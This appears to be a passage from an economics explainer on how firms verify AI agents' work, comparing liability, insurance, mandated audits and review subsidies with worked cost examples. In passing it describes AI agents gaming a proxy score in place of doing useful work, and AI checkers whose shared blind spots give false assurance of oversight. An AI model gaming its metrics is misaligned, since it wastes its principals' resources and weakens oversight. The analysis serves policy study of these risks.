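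Without a common loss, owners spend too much on verification because each counts on the gain available at the current wage. If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the general wage doesn't change. If all firms verify more, they all want more workers, but the number of workers is fixed, so the wage rises. More expensive labour makes useful AI work less profitable, and the agents shift back towards raising the proxy score. A small cut in verification by all owners together would therefore make people better off. With a common loss, more verification also reduces a risk that owners ignore, and either effect can be larger.

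A second, clearer result is that people are better off if firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. This holds if there is some common risk, owners had already made their own best choice, and the risk of a common loss doesn't itself cause too much more waste. The agents have less capacity but waste less of it, so useful output doesn't fall. A shop could apply this by buying a slightly smaller system and testing it more thoroughly. The model doesn't determine how many individual decisions a person should review, because its verification happens in advance.

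The size of the common risk is still a guess. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* used four language models to generate values for a hypothetical software industry. Their twelve central assessments implied a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, but two of their 36 scenarios implied chances of about 68 and 83 percent. Because these figures rest on language models' estimates, they are better for exploring the equations than for setting policy.

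### Where the three models part

This model allows too much verification, while the other two point towards too little, because its wage can change. If the wage were fixed, the reason for overspending would disappear and only the neglected common risk would remain. A fixed wage is the better assumption for a refund desk, because one shop's reviews hardly affect what workers earn, but a worse one for a law that makes every firm in the economy check more.

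The models also differ in what a check requires. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an owner can always buy more verification at a rising price, which fits automated tests of code. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, verification needs experience that takes years to build, which fits a clerk judging whether a photograph shows a genuine crack. If checking does need such experience, giving organisations more reason to check may mainly raise the pay of the few people who can do it.

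Hila's account adds that heavy use eventually makes the results worse, but at the refund desk review disappears because the program gets better. People stop checking in both cases. An observer could tell them apart by the error rate before review, which rises in Hila's account and falls at the refund desk.

### Making organisations pay for the harm

The most direct way to raise s is liability, a legal duty to compensate the people an error harms. If a shop that bears half the loss had to bear all of it, it would review half its files instead of none, and the total cost would fall from 5.00 to 3.75 dollars a request. Regulators would not need to know c or q, because each shop would weigh its own figures.

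This works only if victims claim. If half of them do, s rises to 75 percent instead of 100, and the shop reviews a third of its files. Courts could award higher damages to make up for the missing claims, but they would have to guess how many there are. A shop that paid twice the true loss would review 75 percent of its files, at a total cost of 4.06 dollars. Liability also gives a shop a reason to keep poor records, because a random check that finds an error creates evidence for a claim.

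A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the worst errors. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100 million dollars of damage, and a review costs 5,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars, so the review is worth doing. But a vendor with assets of 1 million dollars has an expected loss of only 100 dollars, so it won't pay for the review.

Harm that builds up from many firms' systems is even harder to address, because no victim can show whose system caused it. A charge on AI capacity avoids the need for proof, but it falls on useful and wasteful capacity alike. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* gives a two-sector example in which agents waste 61 percent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 percent in the other. A small charge on the wasteful sector makes people better off, but the same charge on the other sector makes them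 worse off, because that sector's output raises the value of useful work in the wasteful one. A charge on both helps, though less than a charge on the wasteful sector alone.

A shortage of reviewers also limits how much liability can increase review. Catalini and colleagues expect liability and insurance to raise the budget for verification. If waiting times for outcomes are evenly spread, losing a quarter of all experience cuts the share of tasks that people can afford to verify from 60 to 45 percent. Raising the budget by a third restores the share to 60 percent, but if the higher demand also raises experts' wages by a third, it stays at 45 percent.

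### Insurance

Insurance can help where a company's own assets are too small to cover the harm it causes, because the insurer pays the victims and so has its own reason to demand checks. An insurer with many clients also sees more errors than any one company does, so it can estimate the risks better.

But a badly designed insurance policy lowers s again. If it covers 80 percent of losses for a fixed premium, the shop bears only 20 percent and stops reviewing. Reviewing half the files costs the shop 2.50 dollars a request and cuts error losses by 3.75 dollars, saving the insurer 3.00 and the shop 0.75. If the insurer offered a discount of 2 dollars a request to shops that review half their files, both would be better off.

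The shop then has a reason to report reviews that its clerks never did. The insurer is now the principal and the shop reports to it, so the insurer has to pay for its own checks on those reports.

Insurers also rely on their clients not all suffering losses at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 shops that each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing 1 million dollars, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If the shops all use the same program, and a flaw in it has a 1 percent chance per year of hitting them all, the average is the same, but the insurer faces no claims in most years and a billion dollars in claims in the year the flaw strikes. It could refuse to cover that flaw or go bankrupt paying for it, and in both cases the victims bear much of the loss.

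### Required audits and cheaper reviews

A law that requires reviews doesn't depend on anyone suing. It also removes the advantage of skipping them, so the two shops on the marketplace would each pay 5 dollars instead of 7.50 for their 15 percent files. To enforce the law, an inspector who checks 5 percent of such files would have to fine a shop more than 25 dollars for each missing review, since skipping one saves 1.25 dollars.

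It is hard for a legislator to choose the right amount of review. A rule that people must review half of all decisions is exactly right for a program with risks up to 20 percent. If a better program has risks only up to 5 percent, the same rule costs 2.50 dollars a request and prevents 94 cents of losses. A rule that set a risk threshold would adapt better, but it would give shops a reason to use programs that report lower risks. Requiring review also doesn't raise s, so a shop could comply with careless reviews unless the law also tested how many planted errors its clerks find.

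Cutting the cost of reviews has the same effect on the threshold as raising s. If a shop bears half the loss, a subsidy of 2.50 dollars for each review brings its threshold back to 10 percent, and this doesn't depend on lawsuits or on a defendant who is able to pay. Taxpayers would pay 1.25 dollars a request, and they would need proof that the reviews took place. Shared records of where documents came from could lower c for many shops at once without a subsidy for each review.

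Catalini and colleagues warn that having a second program check the first can create false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. Suppose the second program costs 50 cents a file but catches only 30 percent of the first one's errors. A shop that bears half the loss would have it check two thirds of all files, and about 733 errors a day would still get through, compared with 250 when clerks read the riskiest half. The shop could report that it checks 67 percent of its decisions, even though no person had looked at any of them.
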